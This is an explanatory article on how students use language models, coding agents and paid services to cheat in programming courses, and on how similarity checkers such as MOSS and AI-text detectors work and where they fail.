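# Language models and cheating in programming courses: generating solutions and detecting who wrote them

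## What counts as cheating in a programming course, and what would detecting it mean?

Computing students learn to program largely by writing programs, many of which they hand in as homework. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write such a program in seconds from the text of the assignment. Whether using a model this way is cheating depends on how the course marks homework and what help it allows. Teachers who want to know whether a student did the work have also turned to software, some of which runs on the same kind of model.

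### How courses set and mark homework

Teachers call the first two programming courses of a computing degree CS1 and CS2. *Toward Predicting Success and Failure in CS2* (2020) takes its definitions from international curriculum guidelines: CS1 introduces basic programming and the design of simple algorithms, and CS2 moves on to data structures such as lists, trees and hash tables.

*CS1301* (Joyner, 2026), the autumn syllabus of an online introductory course at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sets exercises and coding problems nearly every week. Software marks them, students may resubmit as often as they like before the deadline, and the stated expectation is that everyone earns full marks. This work counts for half the grade, six online quizzes supervised by camera for 30%, and two paper exams on campus for 20%.

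The marking software usually runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and compares what it prints or returns with the right answer. Programmers call each check a unit test. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 papers on these tools and found that most assess correctness, while few assess readability, organisation or documentation. Teachers often hide some of the tests, because a student who can see them all can write a program that merely prints the expected answers. Tests need exact output and fixed function names, so teachers tend to set short, tightly specified tasks, which also make very good prompts for a language model.

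An exercise from a Finnish online course for working adults gives an idea of the scale. Students had to launch three rockets, printing for each one an opening line, a countdown from 5 to 0 and then "Lift off!". The course used JavaScript; in Python a solution takes five lines:

```python
for rocket in range(1, 4):
    print("Launching rocket", rocket)
    for count in range(5, -1, -1):
        print(count)
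    print("Lift off!")
```

A marking program only has to run this code and compare its 24 lines of output with the 24 expected lines. The comparison does not show how the code was produced or how well its author understood it.

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students to explain code they had written. Of the 65 students whose rocket program passed the tests, 15 gave a wrong or irrelevant explanation of what their inner loop did. A recurring mistake was to say that it prints "Lift off!", which happens outside that loop. Overall, about a third of the students struggled to explain their own code. Any answer earned the same few points, so some students may not have tried hard. The answers date from autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so the gap between writing working code and understanding it existed before such tools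 began to widen it.

Students can submit working code they don't understand without having cheated. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) mentions half-understood templates and lucky trial and error as causes, alongside plagiarism. Code-writing assistants can be another cause. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without and then with GitHub Copilot, which writes code inside the editor. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but they scored no better on questions about the code, though 15 people are too few to rule out a modest gain.

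A larger case is an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, well above CS1 level, whose 247 students were free to use AI assistants. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports that among students who expected automatic marking, the median test score was 100 out of 100 on both exercises that had automatic tests, so the tests barely distinguished between students. The course also ran a 16-minute typed examination in which an AI system questioned each student about specific lines of their own submission. On the last exercise, examination scores rose with students' average grades in the rest of the degree (a rank correlation of 0.42) but were unrelated to code quality (−0.07). Sarne and colleagues have not yet checked the examination against human examiners, so it is safer to read the result as evidence about the tests than as proof that the examination measures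 understanding.

### Copying, buying, delegating and asking for help

Copying from a classmate is the familiar form of cheating, but courses draw the line in different places. Georgia Tech students may show each other their code on a screen but may not send it in a form that someone could paste. Harvard's *Syllabus* for the summer 2026 run of CS50, its introductory course, lets students who need help show their own code to a classmate, but not ask to see the classmate's solution.

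In contract cheating, students pay a contractor to write work that they then submit for credit. Clarke and Lancaster (2006) coined the term in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*. They monitored RentACoder, a site where people invited bids for programming jobs, and identified 12.3% of the requests as contract cheating. The cheating appeared to be habitual, since only 8.1% of the 236 cheaters they identified had made just one request. Manoharan and Speidel, in *Contract Cheating in Computer Science*, later posed as students on the tutoring site Chegg and found that answers to CS1 and CS2 questions were good, quick and cheap enough for routine homework.

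Students can now get solutions from a language model instead of another person. Wholesale delegation means submitting a model's complete solution with few or no changes. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) argue that this is what should be policed, rather than all use of AI, which many courses permit and which can be productive. A good deal of code falls between delegation and unaided work because a person and a model each wrote part of it, or one revised what the other wrote.

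Courses disagree about that middle ground. A student might paste the whole assignment into ChatGPT, read the program it produces, and then write her own solution without copying anything. This breaks a rule at Georgia Tech, where Joyner forbids sending a complete problem description to an AI assistant but encourages students who are stuck to ask one for help. It breaks a different rule at Harvard, where students may use the course's own AI tutor but no outside tool that suggests answers. It breaks no rule in the Bar-Ilan course.

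This student is "Alice" in the first of eight scenarios from the survey in *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues, 2025). In autumn 2024, 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea rated, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether Alice had acted unethically and whether she had broken their own institution's rules. The averages for "unethical" were 2.6 in Canada and 1.78 in Korea, and those for "against the rules" were 2.81 and 1.80. Neither university had a general rule on AI, and the policies in the surveyed courses were identical.

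The answers about rules are a problem for anyone enforcing a policy. People may reasonably differ over ethics, but whether an act breaks a rule should have an answer, and these two groups read the same policy differently. Harrington and colleagues attribute the difference to national culture, particularly Canadian individualism and Korean respect for authority and shared knowledge. Their samples are too weak to support that explanation. The Canadians were non-specialists taking introductory programming, while the Koreans were mostly third- and fourth-year students in data science courses, one of them on data ethics. The two groups may also use the middle of a rating scale differently.

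In both countries, the amount of generated code in the final submission affected judgments more than the understanding Alice showed or the stage at which she used the tool. This fits common sense, but the survey's categories are debatable because it classes five copied and lightly edited lines as a "high" amount.

Views on what counts as cheating differ between students and instructors as well as between countries. *Same Rules, Mixed Messages* (2026), which presents scenarios to students, instructors and teaching assistants, cites earlier studies in which unclear definitions led students and instructors to judge the same behaviour differently. A detector cannot settle these disagreements, because at best it establishes a fact about a program, and the course rules determine whether that fact amounts to an offence.

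### How a model writes code, and how it scores code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After `for rocket in`, for example, it might give `range` a probability of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. To generate code, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the program is complete.

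The same numbers can serve to judge a program that already exists. The software then picks nothing. It runs the model over the finished text and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token actually there. A common summary is perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

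Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. Their perplexity is about 1.3, close to the minimum of 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. If the student replaces the third token with an unusual variable name that has a probability of only 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 6.3.

Models tend to produce text to which models assign high probability, so low perplexity is a reason to suspect a machine. A zero-shot detector uses such numbers without training on labelled examples of human and generated code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) describes several variants, which use the average log probability of the tokens, their rank among the model's candidates, or the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probabilities. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples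 which features go with which kind of author.

Generated code is harder to detect than generated prose. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that when a model scores a program without the assignment, human and generated code look much alike, whereas human and generated prose still differ. The rocket exercise suggests that this is because a competent beginner has little room to write anything unpredictable once the task and programming language are fixed. The paper's method first reconstructs the likely assignment, then measures how uncertain the model is about each token given that assignment.

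### Three questions a detector may answer

*Does this match another submission?* Similarity checkers, the best known of which is MOSS, compare the programs in a class and report shared passages. A teacher can then see the matches by comparing the two programs side by side. The method is suited to detecting copying between classmates. It can also expose bought work, because any Chegg subscriber can read an answer that another subscriber paid for, and two students may submit the same one. It does not show who copied from whom.

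*LLMSniffer* (2026) defines detecting machine-written code as a classification task in which a function takes a piece of code and returns 0 for human-written or 1 for generated. The teacher gets only a verdict or a score, with no second document to compare with the submission. Code written partly by a person and partly by a model fits neither label. A "human" label does not clear the student, because a contractor may have written the code.

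Checking whether a student wrote a program requires something to compare it with, such as the student's earlier programs or process data, meaning records of how the program was written. Manoharan and Speidel discuss looking for changes of style across a student's submissions as a response to custom-made solutions. They point out that this comparison fails if the student hires the same ghostwriter every time, and that tools for comparing style are limited when the work is program code or very short, as most CS1 homework is.

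Whether a student understands a program is a separate question from who wrote it. A student can write a program alone and explain it badly, as the Finnish answers suggest, or have a model write it and then study it until every line makes sense. The Bar-Ilan examination scores understanding and authorship separately so that honest students are not suspected of cheating because they were nervous. It recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 sittings. Staff looked at these cases, and none affected a grade.

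### Counting a detector's mistakes

Imagine a course that bans generated code and receives 200 submissions, 40 of them generated. A detector that looks for machine-written code sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Honest | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of generated submissions that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest submissions that it flags, 8 of 160, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all submissions that are generated, 40 of 200, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged submissions that are generated, 30 of 38, or about 79%.

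In this class the false positive rate is 5%, but the chance that a flagged student is innocent is 8 in 38, or about 21%. That chance grows as generated submissions become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

Research papers often condense the table into a single score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, and is 0.77 for the generated submissions here. F1 is 0.94 when "honest" is the class to find, and macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 0.86. Davalos and Zhang, whose own detector scored above 0.99 on simulated delegation, warn that F1 in an experiment does not indicate precision at realistic base rates. Researchers can fill in the whole table because they know where each program came from, but a teacher sees only the bottom row, 38 flags among 200 submissions, and cannot tell which eight are wrong.

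## How much cheaper has it become to get a finished assignment?

Before language models, a student who didn't want to write a program needed someone else to write it. The student had to pay and wait, could not be sure of the quality, and often left a trace that a teacher could find. For CS1 and CS2 work, models have cut the price and the wait to almost nothing and made a good answer more likely. The trace has also moved from public websites to private accounts.

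### What a bought assignment cost

Some companies wrote assignments to order. Manoharan and Speidel report that one New Zealand firm, assignments4u, sold an estimated 12,000 assignments at an average of NZ$400 each, though the estimate does not separate programming from other subjects. Ghostwriters also advertise on general freelance sites such as Fiverr and Freelancer, much as they did on RentACoder. A student might use one of these sites for a large programming project, but Manoharan and Speidel consider them expensive and slow for small homework questions.

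Premium orders were generally no better than standard ones when Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan bought 54 pieces of work from 18 companies, according to Manoharan and Speidel's summary of the study. Most of the work fell below the pass mark, and some of it came late. In a separate study by Lines, however, most of the 26 history essays bought deserved a pass. Both studies tested written work rather than programs.

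The tutoring site Chegg made small jobs cheap. A subscription cost US$20 a month and gave students access to the shared archive of answers and let them ask 20 new questions, so a student who asked all 20 paid US$1 per answer. Further questions cost US$3 each. From information on the site, Manoharan and Speidel guessed that it might receive between 10,000 and 40,000 questions on an average day.

Students who bought answers on Chegg risked being caught, because anyone could view the questions, even without an account. In 2019 the two researchers' department at the University of Auckland had two large cheating incidents. In a first-year programming course, nearly 10% of the 296 students colluded during an online test, and one of them posted the questions on Chegg and got answers while the test was running. In a second-year course on computer systems, each of the 216 students received an individual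 version of the weekly assignments. Staff found 32 postings on Chegg, covering 7 of the 11 assignments, and could tell from the details which student had received each version. The university successfully prosecuted six students.

For this reason, Manoharan and Speidel recommend individual versions of the assignment, each containing a made-up word that a search engine will find nowhere else. Some teachers have even sold planted solutions. These methods all work only if the student asks for help somewhere a teacher can look.

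### Thirty questions for Chegg and ChatGPT

The best direct comparison of contract cheating services with language models is *Contract Cheating – Dead or Reborn?*, by Manoharan, Speidel and colleagues (2023). They wrote 30 questions typical of CS1 and CS2: seven on computer systems, seven on algorithms and data structures, and 16 on programming. They labelled each question as part of a graded assessment and gave its marks and due date.

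The researchers posted the questions on Chegg in 2020. In 2022 they posted reworded versions, with some of the data changed so that Chegg would not link them to the old answers. In 2023 they gave the 2022 versions to ChatGPT. They marked all the answers with the same scheme and recorded how long each took. The table gives the average mark in each category, counting unanswered questions as zero, and the median wait for answered questions.

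| Category | Chegg 2020 | Chegg 2022 | ChatGPT 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer systems (7) | 43%, 60 min | 14%, 65 min | 89%, under 1 min |
| Algorithms and data structures (7) | 100%, 44 min | 100%, 49 min | 94%, under 1 min |
| Programming (16) | 85%, 8 min | 89%, 44 min | 100%, under 1 min |
| All questions (30) | 79%, 17 min | 74%, 49 min | 96%, under 1 min |

Chegg already did well on programming questions, so ChatGPT had little room to improve on its marks. The larger difference was in reliability. In 2020, Chegg answered one programming question wrongly but gave an excellent answer to a reworded version, apparently because a different tutor picked it up. The slowest answer of 2022 took 1,145 minutes (about 19 hours) and was wrong. Six of that year's seven answers on computer systems were wrong or plagiarised. A student who bought one of those could have received no marks and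 faced a plagiarism case.

Chegg's tutors did better than ChatGPT on two questions about minimum spanning trees, which connect a set of points using the least total length. The tutors scored 100% both times, while ChatGPT made mistakes in some steps and scored 80%. On a code-breaking question, ChatGPT scored 40%, where Chegg had scored 80% in 2020 and 0% in 2022. Manoharan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's answers were consistently as good as Chegg's or better, which slightly overstates their results.

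The study is small. The researchers wrote the questions and marked the answers themselves, do not report marking them blind, and took only one answer per question from each source. These weaknesses could shift a mark by a few points, but they could hardly explain the difference in waiting time. ChatGPT was also free or nearly free, while posting all 30 questions on Chegg in a single month would have cost US$50.

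Chegg flagged none of the 60 postings as cheating, although its honour code forbids using the service to cheat. By 2023 it had also stopped giving universities much of the user information it had once supplied for investigations, and students had learned to hide their identities. Students who used Chegg were therefore becoming harder to identify even before they had an alternative to it.

Manoharan and colleagues point out that a teacher can check whether someone has posted a question on Chegg, but no online record shows that a student has put it to ChatGPT. Giving each student a different version of the assignment does not help, because the teacher has nowhere to search for the versions. The teacher also cannot recover a student's answer by asking ChatGPT the same question, since it will normally write a different one.

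*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) draws on seven semesters of teaching a Purdue University course in which students solve algorithmic puzzles. Many of the students Dickey confronted admitted to using ChatGPT or a similar tool, and said they had thought it safer than copying from classmates or from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

### What models can do with harder coursework

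The 2023 version of ChatGPT, now several generations old, already scored full marks on the 16 programming questions, so more recent studies have turned to harder courses and larger assignments.

Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, tested language models on the homework of a second-year OCaml course at McGill University. OCaml has far less public code for models to learn from than Python or Java. The course's ten assignments contain 53 tasks, from basic recursion to parts of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The researchers gave each model a whole assignment at a time and repeated this five times. To reach the top level, "mastery", a solution had to pass every test, use the required techniques and contain nothing superfluous. Two experienced teaching assistants checked what automatic tests would miss.

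The three best of the nine models reached mastery on 74%, 71% and 70% of the tasks. These results would earn a B or B+ under the university's grading policy. The weakest, a small free model, reached it on 16%. Even the strong models sometimes failed to follow instructions, for example by using a technique the assignment prohibited.

These results are already out of date, because the models are from early 2025 or earlier. The test was also harder than real use, because the models had only one attempt at the code. About a tenth of what the best three wrote did not compile, so it could not run. A student would paste the error message back into the model. When the researchers did something similar with broken programs by real students, GPT-4o, one of the three best models, fully repaired 81% of the syntax errors and 76% of the type errors.

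A coding agent is a program that lets a model create and edit files, run the code, read the errors and try again without the student. In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six such agents on 20 projects from a site that automatically tests computer science undergraduates' work. The projects include a bookstore management system and an interpreter for the language BASIC, and the human reference solutions average about ten files each. These projects are much larger than a weekly CS1 exercise and closer to what a student would once have hired a freelancer to do.

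The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5 model, scored 78 out of 100. Automatic tests made up 80% of the score, and a review of whether the code followed the rules made up the other 20%. On projects that it had to build from nothing, it scored 72. The paper's headline figure, an acceptance rate of 27%, is the share of all submissions by all the agents that passed, not the share of projects solved. Agents could submit between 2 and 18 times per project, so the figure includes failed early attempts.

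Every agent left the seat management system out of a program for selling train tickets. Some also wrote correct code that was too slow, or finished the work but never uploaded it. The most complex projects took up to two hours, which is longer than a typical wait on Chegg, but a Chegg tutor would not have built a ten-file project for a dollar.

GPT-5 is no longer the best model available, and evaluators now set tasks that few students could attempt. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), published in October, researchers deleted the main contribution of a computer science paper from its code and asked agents to match it. Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 58% of its runs, and none of the other 11 agents passed half. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), published in November, tested seven models on 100 changes that experienced engineers would ask for in existing software. The best and worst models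 were 35 points apart, and no task was solved by all seven.

If an agent can rebuild the code of a research paper more often than not, it can probably complete an ordinary CS1 or CS2 assignment. However, neither benchmark contains homework, and a high score on research code doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a lecturer's rule against a particular library.

Students also don't need much skill to get a finished assignment. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that novices working with coding agents submitted code as accurate as that of experts, though they understood it less well. Students who bought answers on Chegg had to recognise bad ones themselves, whereas an agent that runs the tests does part of that checking for them.

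### Agents that log in and do the course

Until recently, students using a language model had to copy each question from the course website and paste the answer back in. A browser agent can do this for them, because it can read web pages, click and type.

In September 2025 Perplexity offered students free use of Comet, a browser with such an agent built in, which had cost US$200. Fortune (2025) reported that within weeks a developer posted a 16-second clip in which Comet appeared to complete a web design assignment on the learning site Coursera. The assignment was meant to take 45 minutes, and the developer's only instruction was "Complete the assignment." Perplexity's chief executive replied, "Absolutely don't do this." The clip does not show what mark the work would have received.

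Teachers have seen similar things on Canvas, which many universities use to run their courses. California Virtual Campus, in *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), relays reports from community college staff that agents can log in as a student and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces is now*, tried Comet in a test Canvas account, and it started on the quizzes right away.

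One company sold a product called Einstein AI that it said would log in to a university's learning system, watch the lectures and do the assignments while the student slept, according to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026). The company took it offline within days of its launch in February 2026. Durham University, on a page criticising the service, quotes an advertisement that described Einstein as having "a full virtual computer with a browser", but an advertisement is weak evidence that the product could finish a course.

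Measured results come from a simpler task, filling in online surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents in February 2026. On ordinary surveys, Perplexity's agent finished 21 of 30 attempts, Claude's finished 17, and Gemini's finished none. When the surveys included what the researchers call instructional guidance, Perplexity's agent finished 7 and the other two finished none. A programming course is much longer than a survey, and the agents have had most of a year to improve since. So far, only demonstrations and teachers' reports support the claim that a student can leave an entire course to an agent.

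### What happened to the paid market

Manoharan and colleagues predicted in 2023 that services such as Chegg would not last long as a way to cheat. Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was US$46.5 million, 40% less than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), which points to weaker site traffic and fewer subscriptions.

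Chegg's falling revenue doesn't show how much cheating has moved to ChatGPT. Dickey cites some evidence of such a move, a 2024 study of an introductory programming course whose students switched from answer sites to generated code. But Chegg also sold textbook solutions, flashcards and practice problems, all of which honest students can get from a chatbot too, and its traffic may also have fallen for other reasons.

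University records seem more relevant to the question. UNSW (2025) reports that the Sydney university recorded 530 cases of unauthorised AI use in 2024, up 219% from 166 in 2023. Contract cheating cases fell by 43% in the same year, according to Noise@UNSW's *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*, a student magazine article that draws on the university's full report. Two of the five courses with the most misconduct of all kinds were in computing, an algorithms course with 76 cases and a programming course with 55. In Canada, the University of Saskatchewan's *Misconduct and Academic Appeal Cases* for 2023–24 lists 54 allegations of unpermitted AI use and only six involving commercial sites such as Chegg.

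By contrast, contract cheating cases have risen at Deakin University, also in Australia. Noise@UNSW reports 232 cases there in 2021 and 514 in 2022, and the *2024 Deakin student academic integrity report* gives 969 in 2023 and 1,179 in 2024. Contract cheating was the most common breach at Deakin two years after ChatGPT appeared. The University of Sydney also warns that the contract cheating industry still aggressively targets its students, and suspects that staff miss or fail to report many breaches.

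All these figures depend on what staff noticed and how they classified it. A university that starts looking for generated code will find more of it, and one that gets better at catching ghostwriters will record more contract cheating even if students buy less. The UNSW and Saskatchewan figures are consistent with free models replacing paid help, but Deakin's figures make this uncertain.

Meanwhile, legislators had targeted the sellers of assignments. A 2011 New Zealand law makes it an offence to provide a service with intent to give a student an unfair advantage, and Ireland passed a similar law in 2019. Both laws also forbid advertising such services. In the United States, 17 states have laws against contract cheating. When Manoharan and Speidel reviewed these laws in 2020, no prosecution had led to a sentence. The most successful case, against assignments4u, was settled during the trial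 for NZ$2 million, less than half of the seller's estimated sales.

Australia followed with its own law in 2020. Chegg was the first company penalised under it, according to *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*, an announcement by TEQSA, the country's higher education regulator. The Federal Court of Australia ordered Chegg to pay A$500,000 plus A$150,000 in costs. The case concerned three assessments at Monash University in 2021 and 2022. One was a programming assignment and another an electronic exam on databases, according to a summary by the law firm Sprintlaw. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that one student handed in an answer with the same errors as the Chegg expert's, and that the maximum penalty was A$1.665 million.

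It is unclear how far such laws apply to language models. Under New Zealand's law, a prosecutor has to show that the seller intended to give a student an unfair advantage. A service like Einstein AI, which advertised that it would do coursework, would therefore be easier to prosecute than a general chatbot that writes the same program for students and professionals.

Students can also sell access to a language model. In spring 2025 Dickey caught a student, whom the paper calls Eve, when Eve opened ChatGPT on a laptop during an investigation into a wave of copied solutions. Eve paid US$20 a month for a premium account, under a name like "Plagiarism Account", and charged at least 12 friends US$2 a month each to use it, a tenth of the price of a Chegg subscription. The fees brought in at least US$24 a month, which covered Eve's subscription and left a small profit.

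The account's history held hundreds of chats from a single week, with homework from most of the second-year computing courses as well as history, English and psychology. Scrolling through that week took 20 minutes. The record was fuller than any search of Chegg would have produced, but Dickey saw it only because Eve opened the laptop.

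## Why do similarity checkers miss generated code?

Similarity checkers catch copied or shared answers by finding passages that two programs have in common. A program newly generated by a language model often has no passages in common with other submissions, because nobody else in the class has handed it in. Teachers can catch some of these programs by generating solutions with a language model themselves and comparing student work against them.

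### How MOSS compares programs

Alex Aiken wrote MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) in 1994, and it is still the standard checker in computing courses. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, describe how it works. Take this fragment, which adds up a list of prices:

```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

MOSS first removes differences that don't matter. The details vary with the programming language, but a simple version deletes the spaces and line breaks and replaces every variable name with the letter V:

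`V=0forVinV:V=V+V`

It then cuts this string into overlapping pieces of equal length. If the pieces are five characters long, the first is `V=0fo`, the second is `=0for`, and the twelfth and last is `V=V+V`. A hash function turns each piece into a number. Identical pieces always get the same number, and different pieces almost never do. Suppose the twelve numbers are:

61, 23, 87, 45, 12, 70, 38, 94, 56, 19, 82, 33

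Keeping every number for every submission would take too much space, so MOSS keeps a sample. It slides a window of, say, four numbers along the sequence one place at a time and keeps the smallest number in each window. The first window (61, 23, 87, 45) gives 23. The next four windows all give 12, the sixth gives 38, and the last three give 19. The fragment's fingerprints are therefore 23, 12, 38 and 19. Schleimer and colleagues call this method winnowing.

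Suppose a classmate copies the fragment, renames all the variables and changes the last line to `amount += item`. The new names make no difference. The new last line changes only the final pieces, so the numbers become 61, 23, 87, 45, 12, 70, 38, 94, 74, 29, 65. The fingerprints are now 23, 12, 38 and 29, and three of the four match the original.

A third student writes `total = sum(prices)`. This gives the same result but shares no five-character pieces with the original, so MOSS finds no match.

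Simpler ways of choosing the sample work less well. If MOSS kept every fourth number, one extra character at the top of a file would shift all the later positions and could hide a complete copy. An older method keeps only the numbers divisible by a fixed value, but it can skip long passages. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, it kept nothing from one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters.

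Winnowing keeps a number from every window, so it always detects a long enough match. If the pieces are *k* characters long and each window holds *w* numbers, two programs that share a passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters (eight in the example) will share at least one fingerprint. Matches shorter than *k* characters never count, so MOSS ignores common phrases of the programming language.

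The sample is also small. Two neighbouring windows cover *w* + 1 numbers, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these numbers is the first or last. On random data this happens with probability 2/(*w* + 1), so a window of 100 keeps about 2% of the numbers. The proportion kept from the web pages was very close to that.

MOSS indexes where each fingerprint occurs, so it can find submissions that share fingerprints without first comparing every pair. It ignores code that the teacher supplied, ranks pairs of submissions by the number of fingerprints they share, and shows the teacher the matching passages.

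JPlag, another widely used checker, translates each program into a sequence of tokens such as "loop begins" or "assignment". It then searches two full sequences, rather than a sample of each, for the longest stretches they share. It scores the pair from 0 to 1 according to how much of the two programs those stretches cover.

Schleimer and colleagues write that no user has ever reported a false positive from MOSS. They mean that it has never matched two different pieces of text by accident, but a correct match doesn't establish that a student cheated. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) quotes MOSS's maintainers, who advise that "the argument for plagiarism should stand on its own" once a teacher has examined the code.

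When a similarity checker flags two programs, the match is usually due to copying. In a competitive programming course at Purdue, a teaching assistant ran the similarity checker MOSS and Dickey reviewed each flagged case. About 80% were obviously the same program, 19% were recognisable rewrites, and 1% were false alarms.

### Programs without an original

Similarity checkers can miss a generated program because it may have no original to match. A model normally writes a different program for each request, and even if two students get similar ones, MOSS can match them only if both students submit them. Copied code still has an original that a teacher might find, even if a student disguises it. Researchers have built tools that disguise copied code automatically, as well as checkers that resist those tools.

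Biderman and Raff (2022) were apparently the first to test this on programming homework, in *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models*. They presented their results in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. They used GPT-J, which anyone could use for free on a website.

They used an existing collection of seven beginners' exercises in Java, from printing "Welcome to Java" five times to adding up the diagonal of a small table of numbers. Each exercise came with an original solution, 15 solutions that teaching assistants had written independently, and 49 to 54 deliberate plagiarisms of the original. The plagiarisms had six levels, from changing only the comments (level 1) to changing the program's logic (level 6).

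Biderman and Raff generated solutions with GPT-J and ran MOSS on all the programs. In the table, 1 means complete similarity to the original solution.

| Exercise | Level 1 copies | Level 6 copies | Independent solutions | GPT-J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Print a line five times | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Area and volume of a cylinder | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Body mass index | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
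| Miles to kilometres | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.44 | none correct |
| Reverse a number's digits | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Reverse ten numbers | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Sum of a diagonal | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

GPT-J's programs were less similar to the original than the independent solutions were on four exercises, and equally similar on one. They were more similar only on the first exercise, which leaves almost no room for variety. A teacher who relied on MOSS would have had no reason to single them out. By MOSS's measure, GPT-J's solutions weren't especially similar to each other either.

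The researchers also checked whether GPT-J had memorised the answers. They searched its training data for exact matches of 20 tokens or more and found neither the exercises nor the generated solutions. Even a checker with access to all of that data would therefore have found no long exact match for these programs.

The experiment was small, and GPT-J was poor at programming by today's standards. More than half of its 105 attempts contained no code. Biderman and Raff counted 31 as correct, but only 11 of these had no errors before they made light corrections by hand. The score for reversing a number's digits comes from a single program. The exercises were also tiny, so the results are weak evidence about larger assignments. Current models no longer need the corrections, but better programs aren't necessarily harder to match, since good solutions may resemble one another more than flawed ones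 do.

Dickey summarises a later experiment with ChatGPT that had a similar result. MOSS measured less similarity between ChatGPT's solutions and students' programs than among the students' programs. In principle, a submission that resembles nobody else's could stand out, but Dickey considers this sign too subtle to be useful in practice.

MOSS now finds few suspicious cases in some courses. In a C programming course at Purdue in spring 2026, it found only about two or three per assignment, according to Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*. People sometimes notice what a checker misses. Teaching assistants uncovered the wave of copied solutions that led Dickey to Eve, the student with the shared ChatGPT account, when they saw students using an obscure technique that the course would not teach for another two topics. Dickey then went through the accepted submissions by hand and found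 15 students who had used the technique.

### Adding generated solutions to the pool

If a checker has no generated program to compare submissions with, a teacher can ask a language model for one. The checks in Dickey's course include several generated solutions, along with solutions from GitHub. When students protest, Dickey can sometimes tell them that their code matches ChatGPT's exactly.

A student whose code matches a solution the teacher generated privately can't have copied that solution, as they could have copied a classmate's. The teacher's solution is only a sample of what the student might have received from the same model. The match's value as evidence therefore depends on whether the model's answers to the same task resemble each other and whether students who work alone write something different.

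Bashir tested both in *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code* (2025). The study used 28 exercises in C from an introductory course, with student submissions from 2016 and 2017, before ChatGPT existed. Bashir asked ChatGPT to solve each exercise in 14 different ways and used Dolos, another similarity checker, to compare the programs.

The students' programs had little in common with the generated ones, particularly on longer exercises. The generated programs were much more alike, with 83% similarity among those from the first five ways of asking. All 14 ways fell into five groups, and Bashir concludes that a teacher needs only about five generated solutions per exercise. A request meant to make the output harder to recognise lowered the similarity to 42%, but it rose to 90% after the teacher did some cleaning up.

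These results seem to conflict with Biderman and Raff's finding that GPT-J's solutions were varied. The two studies used different checkers and exercises, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The models may also differ in how varied their code is. GPT-J often made mistakes, which can take many forms, whereas ChatGPT tends to produce short, tidy code. If that is the reason, better models could make generated solutions easier to match, at least when the student and the teacher use the same model.

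Bashir also tested the method with 43 students in an introductory course. For each of two assignments, each student submitted one program they had written themselves and one that an AI tool had generated. They could earn bonus marks if the generated program differed from the teacher's examples. The method told the two kinds apart with more than 96% accuracy.

That is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Both assignments were longer than 16 lines, and every program was supposed to be entirely the student's or entirely the tool's. Code that mixed the two would probably be harder to classify. The study was also designed so that half of the submissions were generated, so the accuracy doesn't show how often the method would be wrong in a class where most students had worked honestly.

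Bashir suggests handing out the generated solutions with the assignment, so students know what the teacher will compare their work with. This might deter some students, but it also gives the whole class a set of likely answers. A teacher who keeps the solutions private can still run the comparison.

### The same assignments before and after ChatGPT

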